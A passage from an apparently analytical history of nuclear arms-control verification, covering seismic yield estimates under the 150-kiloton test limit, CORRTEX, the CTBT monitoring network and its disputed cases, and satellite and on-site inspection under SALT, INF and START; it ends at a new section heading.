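From 1976 the Air Force office that ran the American monitoring network reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction. The data suggested a correction of 0.35, but the panel recommended only about half that because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating any Soviet test. With the smaller correction, a 150-kiloton test would still look like 250 kilotons, and any test above about 90 kilotons would seem to violate the treaty.

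The government raised the correction several times over the next decade, but the disagreement continued. By 1985 Washington had sent Moscow 13 inquiries about tests that seemed too large, and Moscow had sent eight in return. Throughout the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit.

Officials gave several reasons. Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations on testing, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons could have been as large as 300. He argued that most Soviet land-based missile warheads by then had yields of around 500 kilotons, so tests at 300 to 450 would be militarily useful. He also complained that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory and were extrapolating from very different geology.

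Barker's range fairly described a factor-of-two uncertainty, but it made the extreme case sound typical. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in forty of appearing to be within the limit. In 1988 William Burns, the head of the US arms control agency, told Congress that a Soviet violation was likely, on the grounds that the government could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. His argument was weaker than Barker's, because that kind of uncertainty is a reason to want better data but isn't evidence of cheating.

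Some analysts also found the pattern of Soviet tests suspicious. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan became markedly bigger about two years after the treaty was signed, as if the Soviet Union had first obeyed the limit and then abandoned it. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Moscow might simply have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

The Office found that the estimates were consistent with compliance. With a bias correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many came out above the limit. If a country tests right at 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will appear slightly above the limit. Sykes and colleagues used P waves and, where possible, surface waves to calculate the yields of the six largest Kazakhstan explosions between 1976 and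 1986, which averaged 149.7 kilotons.

Sykes's later work, with more precise methods, narrowed the range further. Five explosions between 1976 and mid-1988 still had estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, the highest at 170 kilotons. Many others clustered around 138 kilotons, as one would expect if the Soviet Union designed its tests to stay just under the limit, and American tests showed a similar peak. Sykes acknowledged that a breach of 10 percent or less could have escaped notice. A larger one would probably have stood out, as a 193-kiloton Soviet test did in July 1973, before the limit applied.

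### A cable beside the bomb

In 1986 the Reagan administration proposed to measure yields on site with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments at the surface send pulses down the cable to measure how much of it remains. A more powerful explosion crushes the cable faster.

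A formula developed at Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, relates the radius R of the shock wave in metres to the time t in milliseconds and the yield W in kilotons:

R = 6.29 × W^0.175 × t^0.475.

The formula applies during a short interval when the type of rock has relatively little effect on the shock wave. For a 150-kiloton explosion, this interval lasts from about half a millisecond to 2.6 milliseconds after detonation. At one millisecond, the formula gives a distance of 15.1 metres from the centre to the shock front. Doubling the yield to 300 kilotons increases that distance to only 17.1 metres. An error of one metre in locating the cable therefore changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons, so technicians have to survey the hole very carefully.

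The administration expected CORRTEX to have an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons at Soviet sites, if Americans had tested in similar rock before. It compared this with a factor of two for seismology. The method was attractive to the Senate, and to anyone who distrusted Soviet declarations, because American technicians would take the measurement themselves.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the comparison was unfair to seismology. It estimated that seismic methods could already reach a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 with existing resources. Calibrating the Soviet site with a few explosions of known yield could bring that down to 1.3, the same as CORRTEX. CORRTEX could supply the yields for calibration, after which foreign technicians would no longer need to attend tests. Administration witnesses told a congressional committee that the study was flawed, but supplied no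 technical evidence when the committee asked for it.

CORRTEX also had practical drawbacks. A long container or an oddly placed bomb could distort the shock wave, so the testing side would have to accept limits on how it arranged its experiments. The method became unreliable at low yields. According to the study's *Executive Summary*, it could not detect a secret test, because it required the host to announce the explosion and cooperate in advance. It therefore could not help monitor a complete ban.

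### Private stations and a joint experiment

The seismic data that Barker wanted started to become available after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986 to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. Moscow had suspended testing, but the scientists could still study how the local rock carried seismic waves by using chemical explosions of known size. An instrument 255 kilometres away clearly recorded an explosion of only 0.01 kilotons (ten tons).

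In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the plan. The following year a consortium of American universities reached its own agreement with the Soviet Academy on a network that was to grow to about 20 stations.

The two governments began formal talks on new verification arrangements in November 1987, and in 1988 they held the Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's scientists measure one explosion, with a planned yield between 100 and 150 kilotons, at its test site. The governments kept the detailed results secret, but some reached the press.

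The first explosion, in Nevada, embarrassed the American side. CORRTEX measured it at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Soviet reports said that distant seismometers had given 140, the planned yield. US officials insisted that the test had complied with the treaty. The measurements could not disprove this, since 163 kilotons is well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. Similar readings from Soviet tests had contributed to a US charge that the Soviet Union had likely violated the treaty. In 2005, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the experiment on the Soviet side, said that the true yield had been 180 kilotons.

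The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September. According to press reports that Sykes cites, the American on-site measurement was 115 kilotons and the Soviet one was 122. Sykes and a colleague found both figures consistent with the P-wave relations they had worked out for the site, while surface waves gave a maximum of 145 kilotons. One match cannot establish how accurate a method is. The experiment was more valuable for calibration, because it was the first Soviet test at the site whose yield outsiders had measured themselves.

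### Real doubt and useful doubt

Van der Vink and Paine contend that the main obstacle to further limits was American unwillingness to stop testing, and that officials exaggerated the weakness of seismology to relieve pressure for a full ban. They cite Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who had recently left office and who opposed a test ban. He wrote in 1988 that some of his former colleagues regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues", because the more time negotiators spent on a method that was useless for a full ban, the easier it would be to resist one. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* much the same.

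The administration's handling of data is also hard to reconcile with a search for accuracy. It told Congress in June 1988 that comparing CORRTEX results with data from seismic stations on Soviet territory would serve "no practical purpose", and in the same testimony complained that there were too few data to support the accuracy claimed for seismology. It later declined to publish the yields Moscow had supplied, although Soviet officials reportedly had no objection.

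Neither critic was neutral. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, on whose advisory panel Sykes sat, and Paine worked for the group that set up the private stations. But even the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons and had an obvious interest in continued testing, supported them on Soviet compliance. It concluded from its own statistical studies that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons, and the head of its verification programme told the Senate so in 1987.

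Some of van der Vink and Paine's other evidence fits their argument less well. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, then withdrew the offer over export controls after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Van der Vink and Paine treat this as part of a strategy for avoiding a full ban, but Carter, the president at the time, had come to office seeking one.

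The administration's best answer was that the 1974 protocol would have required the United States to accept whatever yields Moscow declared for its calibration tests. If the Soviet Union had exploded 150 kilotons and declared 100, American analysts would have underestimated every later test by a third, and a 225-kiloton explosion would have passed as 150. Only an independent measurement, not more seismometers, could have exposed the error. Many experts shared the administration's doubts about accepting the declarations unchecked.

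Sykes later found that published Soviet yields agreed closely with a calibration based on explosions elsewhere. The more recent *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) also found a very good fit with yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s. But senators did not have this evidence in 1987, and some of it came from the joint experiment that Washington's demands helped bring about.

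This justifies a few on-site measurements to calibrate the site, but not the charge of likely cheating or the claim that every large test needed a cable beside it. The technical case for those two claims was poor, and Van der Vink and Paine's political explanation is convincing for at least part of the administration. Their further claim that the dispute delayed a full ban is harder to establish. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, openly opposed further limits on testing and could have refused a full ban without any argument about seismology, though the dispute probably made it easier for them to refuse.

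### The protocol of 1990

The two governments signed the new protocol on 1 June 1990. It gives each side three main rights to verify the other's tests. If a test has a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the verifying side may measure the shock wave on site, record the explosion at designated seismic stations in the testing country, or do both. If the planned yield is above 35 kilotons, it may send inspectors to examine the site and collect rock samples, but above 50 kilotons it may do so only if it is not measuring the shock wave.

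The protocol also guaranteed chances to calibrate. If a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other country could still measure the shock waves from two of its largest tests. The stated purposes were to build confidence and to improve the verifying side's national technical means. The protocol thus combined the routine on-site measurement that the administration had demanded with something close to the use of CORRTEX that the Office of Technology Assessment had recommended.

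In its annual report to Congress in February 1990, the Bush administration had already dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence suggested some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. On 25 September the Senate consented unanimously to both treaties. Its resolution endorsed both continued testing and negotiations towards a complete ban. The administration said it would not consider further limits until it had experience with the new protocol, but it did not specify how much experience.

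American technicians never had a chance to use the protocol at a Soviet test. The rights it granted applied only to tests held at least 200 days after the treaty entered into force, which meant from late June 1991. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, and Russia inherited a moratorium.

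## The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and its monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Thirty years later it still has no legal force, because nine of the countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network already operates provisionally and is more than 90 percent complete. Scientists began designing such a network in 1976, two decades before the treaty.

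### Twenty years of trials

Seismologists had met in Geneva on and off since 1958 to discuss how to verify a ban on underground tests. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after a 1973 meeting that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. Sweden proposed a standing group, and in July 1976 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both Cold War alliances and from countries outside them, such as India and Sweden. Diplomats would decide whether to ban tests, while the group had to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way to exchange their data, and centres to process it.

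At first the group could exchange very little data because telex lines carried only about 80 bits a second. Each station would report a few measurements for each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude, and would send the full recording, which was many times larger, only when someone asked about a particular event.

The first worldwide trial, in 1984, used the short reports and exposed several weaknesses. The smallest event the network could detect varied greatly from region to region, as the Center for Seismic Studies' *Technical Report for the Period 1 October* (1987) describes. The network often detected an event but did not record enough data to locate it well or identify it. Many signals matched no known event.

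For the second trial, in 1991, stations also sent full recordings by fast links to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. The third began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and replaced the four centres with a single prototype in Arlington. More than 50 countries took part. By the time the prototype closed in February 2000, it had catalogued 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. Its software then moved to the permanent centre in Vienna, which now receives more than ten thousand times as much data each day as the 1991 trial exchanged.

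Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four planned technologies and gave the group much of the credit. As its former scientific secretary he may have been biased, but the seismic network was already in a full-scale trial before the treaty existed. Later evidence also supported the underlying seismology. In the late 1960s the United States had agreed to pay for a large array of seismometers in south-eastern Norway. After the Cold War, researchers compared the array's recordings with US and Soviet test records and found that it had recorded every test, according to the Norwegian peace research institute PRIO.

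### The phased approach that nobody tried

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, whose study of Soviet yields helped to undermine the charge of cheating, suggested how the superpowers could lower the 150-kiloton limit in steps, starting from what seismologists could already monitor. It saw no credible way to hide a test above ten kilotons. Between one or two kilotons and ten, a cheater might muffle the explosion in a large cavity in salt. Below one or two kilotons, cavities in other kinds of rock would also work, and nobody had shown that a network could reliably tell a muffled test from a mining blast or a small earthquake.

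The Office estimated that full muffling, or decoupling, makes an explosion's low-frequency waves about 70 times weaker but its high-frequency waves only seven to ten times weaker. High-frequency waves fade with distance, so monitors would need stations inside the country they were watching.

The plan therefore began with a ten-kiloton limit and a network designed to monitor tests of one or two kilotons. The Soviet Union would accept seismic stations across its territory. The parties would confine tests to a designated site, set off a few calibration explosions, and give notice of large chemical blasts. After some years of operation, they would know how well the network performed and could lower the limit to whatever it could verify. They could repeat the process at regular reviews.

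This would have reduced the danger of lock-in, because the more secretive party would have accepted the stronger monitoring before the tighter limit. But it would also have approved smaller tests for years, during which the laboratories could have argued that they still needed such tests. The Office acknowledged that it was considering only seismology, and noted that governments might reasonably prefer a complete ban if they thought a few undetected small tests would matter little.

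Governments went straight from a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests to banning them entirely. The Soviet Union, France and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, and a US law passed that year called for a complete ban by September 1996. Diplomats negotiated the treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. India blocked its adoption there, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3 (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

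### What the network detects

The International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The Vienna-based body that runs it is usually called the CTBTO, though it is formally a preparatory commission for the future organisation of that name. It had certified 307 of the facilities by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026).

Just over half of the planned stations, 170, are seismic and monitor for underground explosions. Eleven hydroacoustic stations cover the oceans, where sound travels so far that a few instruments are enough. Sixty infrasound stations measure the low-frequency pressure waves that explosions send through the air. The other 80 stations collect radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test because it hardly reacts with rock. The laboratories analyse samples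 from these stations.

To locate an underground event, analysts compare the times at which its waves reach different stations. If the event happens at time t₀ and depth h, the first wave should reach station i at

tᵢ = t₀ + T(dᵢ, h),

where dᵢ is the distance to the station and T is the travel time that seismologists expect for that distance and depth. There are four unknowns (latitude, longitude, depth and time), so analysts need at least four measurements. A computer adjusts the unknowns until the predicted arrival times fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. The result is more accurate when stations surround the event than when they all lie on one side.

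The depth of a seismic event can be enough to rule out an explosion, because nobody can bury a bomb 30 kilometres deep. Analysts can estimate depth from the energy that travels up from the source, reflects off the surface and follows the first wave to distant stations. The delay is roughly 2h/v, where h is the depth and v is the speed of the wave. At six kilometres a second, an earthquake 30 kilometres down produces an echo ten seconds after the first wave, while a bomb one kilometre down produces one after a third of a second. For shallow events, analysts compare P waves with surface waves, because an earthquake usually produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion of the same magnitude.

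These methods cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. Analysts can identify a nuclear explosion from radioactive xenon if the gas escapes and the wind carries it to a station, but they must first rule out reactors and medical isotope factories as the source.

The data centre automatically produces lists of events, which analysts then correct. It also marks events with clearly natural features. It gives the data to member states and leaves them to judge whether anyone has violated the treaty.

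### North Korea and the 500-tonne threshold

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, one each in 2006, 2009, 2013 and 2017 and two in 2016. The network detected all of them. The first was the smallest, with a yield below one kiloton, and took place when many stations were not yet in place.

Evidence that the explosions were nuclear was less consistent. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in northern Canada measured xenon that analysts traced to North Korea. The network found none after the larger 2009 test. In 2013, xenon took 55 days to reach a station in Japan. North Korea had announced the tests, so nobody needed xenon to prove that they had happened, but this evidence would have mattered much more if the government had denied them.

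According to CTBTO (2026), the network's current threshold is about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for the treaty, says the system works better than its negotiators envisioned. The threshold presumably applies to unmuffled explosions, and a well-muffled test could be considerably larger and still escape identification.

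The network can also help dispel rumours. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, rejected social media claims that two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests, Rudaw reported in April 2026.

### Forty-four signatures that all have to count

The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states ratify it. These are the members of the Geneva conference that had nuclear power or research reactors when the treaty was drawn up. Of these, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not ratified parties. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, according to *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit.

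Requiring all 44 states to ratify ensures that the treaty can never bind some nuclear powers and leave others free, but it gives each of the 44 a veto. If every government had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. In practice, governments respond to one another's decisions, which can make ratification more or less likely. The Obama administration hoped that American ratification would encourage China to follow. Russia revoked its ratification on 2 November 2023, saying it was matching the United States.

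The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 in favour, 51 against and one voting "present". President Clinton had sent it to the Senate in September 1997, but Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee responsible, refused to take it up. After Democrats pressed for action, the Republican leader offered a vote at short notice in the autumn of 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service, both sides then realised that the treaty was far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Many senators wanted to postpone the vote, but that required unanimous consent and a few objected.

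Doubts about verification were easier to defend then than now, because the prototype data centre was still in use and many stations had not been built. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that verification was better than people generally supposed, and that adversaries could not significantly advance their weapons through tests too small to detect. The Bush administration still opposed ratification. Its stated reason in 2007 was that a future president might have to test an ageing warhead, a concern that better seismology could not address. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but never pressed for a vote.

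Poor monitoring is an even less plausible reason for Russia's withdrawal. Russia completed the last of its 32 monitoring stations in August 2023, three months before it revoked its ratification, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*.

### Two tremors twelve seconds apart

In late October 2025, after President Trump threatened to resume American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, the CTBTO asserted that its network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). This claim was too strong, as the organisation's own statements on a disputed event a few months later showed.

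In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests and preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, as quoted in NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test*. The US government alleged that China conducted one test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site, and tried to reduce the seismic signals. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, said he had "virtually no doubt", according to bne IntelliNews' *US official confident China shook Kazakhstan with underground nuclear weapons test* (2026). China denied the charge.

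Floyd answered on 6 February that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February he added that it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese foreign-policy institute, reports both statements. The statements are compatible because detecting a tremor is much easier than identifying its cause. Floyd said that both events were far below the 500-tonne level and that the data could not establish their cause.

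ThePrint reported that a station in Kazakhstan recorded the tremors. The coordinates Floyd gave are almost 60 kilometres apart, but each location can be off by tens of kilometres for such weak events, so the distance is only weak evidence against a single test site.

The American account is physically possible. If decoupling makes the signal 70 times weaker, a 300-tonne nuclear explosion would look like an explosion of about four tonnes without decoupling. A small earthquake or a chemical blast could produce a similar signal, so the seismic record is compatible with the accusation but gives it little support. Washington may have other intelligence, but nobody has independently confirmed the charge, and Kimball reports that civilian networks also found the evidence inconclusive.

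The United States has since tried to improve its own ability to detect nuclear tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off an underground chemical explosion to study low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a muffled nuclear test.

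Better sensors might still not settle accusations about the smallest tests. The five oldest nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, but it permits "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of one. A test that barely sustains a chain reaction may release too little energy for distant instruments to detect. In April 2020 the State Department accused Russia of tests that had produced some nuclear yield. It gave no details, Russia denied the charge, and the network could not settle the dispute.

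If the National Academy panel was right, a state gains so little from very small tests that even weak monitoring may deter them. But weak monitoring also prevents an innocent state from proving that it hasn't cheated. The United States treated an unverifiable accusation against China as a reason to consider resuming its own tests, so the uncertainty threatened the ban whether or not China had cheated.

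### Inspectors with nowhere to go

In such a dispute, the treaty would allow a member state to request an on-site inspection. The organisation's 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to approve. This procedure is unavailable until the treaty enters into force, so the United States, which has not ratified it, cannot request an inspection that might support its accusation.

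An inspection would work best soon after a suspicious event, because inspectors would look for small aftershocks and for short-lived radioactive gases such as xenon-133, which has a half-life of about five days. Washington made its accusation public more than five years after the tremors. Drilling might still have found longer-lived traces, but only if inspectors knew where to drill.

The organisation held a mock inspection in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, following earlier ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman (2026) reported in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* that teams searched about 900 square kilometres for planted evidence. One group played the inspectors and others played the inspected state and its accusers. Floyd told Kommersant in *Меня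 тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part.

Of the agreements discussed so far, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is the only one whose monitoring has matured while the treaty has not entered into force. Scientists could improve the network through small technical decisions, and most governments could contribute without giving up much. Ratification requires a government to give up nuclear testing for good, and better instruments do not make that easier for a government that wants to keep the option. The provisional network may weaken the case for ratifying, since states that have signed but not ratified can use its data without accepting inspectors.

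Provisional cooperation is also easier to interrupt. After an explosion at a Russian military site in August 2019, four of Russia's six radionuclide stations stopped sending data. Two resumed within weeks. Some suspected that Moscow had switched the stations off to hide radioactive releases.

States could narrow the gap before the treaty enters into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments. Kimball's organisation and other groups had proposed similar measures at the test sites in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature.

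## US–Soviet arms limits from satellites to on-site inspection

Limits on long-range missiles depended on satellite photographs rather than the seismology used for test bans. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union used these photographs to count each other's missile silos. By 1991, through a series of separate treaties, they had agreed to let each other's inspectors look under the nose cones of their missiles. Nearly all of that access has since ended.

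### What a satellite could count

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and SALT I froze offensive launchers for five years. The United States could keep its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Each country could add some submarine launch tubes if it dismantled older launchers.

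Missile silos take a long time to build and never move, so satellites could count them well. The American CORONA satellites photographed large areas in coarse detail from 1960, and GAMBIT satellites took close-ups of chosen sites from 1963. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, by 1968 analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had established no new missile complexes in the past year.

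In both agreements, the two sides promised not to interfere with this kind of monitoring or hide from it. Article V of *SALT I* (1972) banned only "deliberate concealment measures" and did not require changes to existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could presumably continue. The promises were fairly easy to make because Moscow wanted to protect its own satellites too.

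The talks also helped secure funding for better satellites. In spring 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, which was meant to cover as much ground as CORONA in as much detail as GAMBIT. A CIA official then pointed out that the American proposals for SALT relied on photographs from HEXAGON, and the White House restored the program. But officials at the agency that ran the satellites worried that the negotiators expected too much of the satellites.

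### The warheads left out

Satellites cannot see inside a closed silo. SALT I limited launchers but not stored missiles or the number of warheads on each missile. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982) attributes this choice partly to the limits of monitoring. SALT I also let both sides replace their missiles with better ones.

The better missiles carried MIRVs, several warheads that a single missile releases towards different targets. The freeze left the United States with 1,710 long-range missiles, including 656 on submarines. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan that these missiles carried about 5,900 warheads, or roughly 3.5 each, compared with 3,700 for the Soviets.

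A ban on flight tests might have stopped MIRVs without inspectors. Enforcing a ban on deployment would have required looking inside missiles, but radars and satellites could observe flight tests. US defence secretary Harold Brown later told the Senate that a new weapon needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can rely on it. A flight-test ban therefore had to come before testing was complete. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests of its Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more for the following year, for a total of 28.

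Gerard Smith, who was about to lead the American delegation, proposed freezing MIRVs and missile defences. Nixon forbade him to present the plan. Washington later offered a MIRV ban, but only with on-site inspection, which Nixon had told Smith to insist on. Smith and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, suspected that this condition was meant to make Moscow refuse, and Kieninger shares their suspicion in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), the American terms also required the Soviet Union to dismantle early-warning radars.

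A ban on MIRV tests would have been hard to reconcile with American spy satellites, which dropped their film to Earth in capsules. HEXAGON would carry four. Colonel Lew Allen, an officer in the satellite programme, reported that his office could not write a verifiable ban on releasing several warheads that would still allow a satellite to release several capsules. This was a serious objection to a ban, but it was hardly Nixon's reason for opposing it, since he privately called MIRVs the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

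Kissinger saw MIRVs as a counterweight to the 200 to 300 new missiles that the Soviet Union was deploying each year. But the Soviet Union began to deploy its own MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles might destroy most of the American ones in a surprise attack, because one missile could now threaten several silos. In December 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully.

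The American MIRV programme was older than the SALT I talks, and its main justification was the missile defence system that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. But once SALT I fixed the number of launchers, putting more warheads on each one was an obvious way to keep expanding. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The ABM Treaty removed much of the original case for MIRVs, but both sides deployed them anyway, so the limits of satellite monitoring explain only part of the build-up.

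### Counting rules and missile signals

SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with hidden warheads by setting rules for counting them. If the Soviet Union had tested a missile type with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if some carried only one. The treaty allowed each side 1,200 launchers for MIRVed ballistic missiles. It also recorded the number of warheads for each type, based largely on flight tests the other side had observed. The figure was ten for the Soviet SS-18 and seven for the American Minuteman III.

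This counting method protected each side against hidden warheads but could count many that did not exist. Lowenthal, writing for the Congressional Research Service, calculated what would happen if the START talks that Reagan had just proposed limited warheads the same way. The 550 Minuteman IIIs carried three warheads each, or 1,650 in total, but would count as carrying seven each, or 3,850. Reagan wanted a ceiling of 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles, so the United States could have kept only 357 Minuteman IIIs, even if it had no other missiles on land. It would also have had a reason to fill each missile to capacity, because the empty places counted anyway.

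Only an inspector could confirm that a missile in its silo carried three warheads. Lowenthal thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse such inspections and the United States might too.

SALT II also covered telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. American stations intercepted these signals and used them to estimate, for example, how heavy a payload the missile could carry. The treaty banned encrypting telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification", which left some encryption legal without specifying how much. Either country could take complaints to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet forum set up under the ABM Treaty, but the commission negotiated disputes rather than ruling on them.

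The Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979. Lowenthal presumed in 1982 that both sides were tacitly observing the treaty's rules on encryption.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had to destroy 2,692 missiles, 846 of them American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Counting silos could not verify compliance, because the missiles travelled on vehicles and the ban also covered missiles in storage.

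Under the INF Treaty, inspectors first checked each side's declared inventory on site. They then watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that the bases had closed, and could return at short notice. From July 1988 each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans had to check what left the plant.

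A total ban was easier for inspectors to verify than a numerical limit would have been. After the deadline for destruction, even one banned missile was a violation, no matter where it was found or how many warheads it carried.

### Practice or a change of policy

By 1987 the two governments had fifteen years of experience with arms limits. They had procedures for dismantling silos and submarine tubes, a commission to handle complaints, and the warhead figures agreed in SALT II. The Soviet Union had also accepted foreign observers at some peaceful nuclear explosions in 1976. All this probably helped the negotiators write a long, detailed treaty quickly.

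But no inspector had visited a missile base in those fifteen years. Moscow then changed its position within months. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, it agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification, according to the official history published with the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021). In February 1987, it announced that it was ready to settle the issue of intermediate-range missiles separately from other disputes. The United States presented a full verification plan in March, and by July Moscow had accepted data exchange, observers at the destruction of missiles, and on-site inspection.

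Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in March 1985, and the new openness extended beyond missiles. In 1986 Moscow let American scientists put seismometers around its nuclear test site, and in 1988 it took part in the Joint Verification Experiment. A change of policy at the top explains much better than experience with SALT why Moscow opened up in several fields at once. If that experience had been the main cause, Moscow would more likely have opened up slowly, and first in missile talks. The policy change also explains why Washington dropped its proposal for inspections anywhere at any time only when Moscow seemed likely to accept it.

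Experience with inspections seems to have mattered more after 1987. By the time the two countries finished negotiating START I, the United States had created an agency to carry out INF inspections, and both countries had trained inspectors and escorts.

### Counting warheads directly

START I, signed in July 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. It provided for a dozen kinds of inspection and exhibition, and for permanent monitors at missile plants. Its telemetry rules went much further than SALT II's. With few exceptions, each side had to transmit its missile test data unencrypted and give the other side the recordings.

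Inspectors could also choose a deployed missile and have its front section opened, up to ten times a year. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could tell that the missile carried no more than the declared number. These inspections let the parties count a Minuteman III as carrying three warheads instead of the seven it had carried in tests. For the 550 missiles in Lowenthal's example, this lowered the count by 2,200 warheads.

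New START, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counted the warheads actually on each missile. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and together they exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026). The treaty was less intrusive than START I in some ways, and the permanent monitors at Votkinsk did not return.

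New START still left some weapons uncounted. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many the bomber could carry, and did not track warheads in storage (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). Both countries kept large reserves of warheads that they could put back on their missiles.

### The inspectors leave

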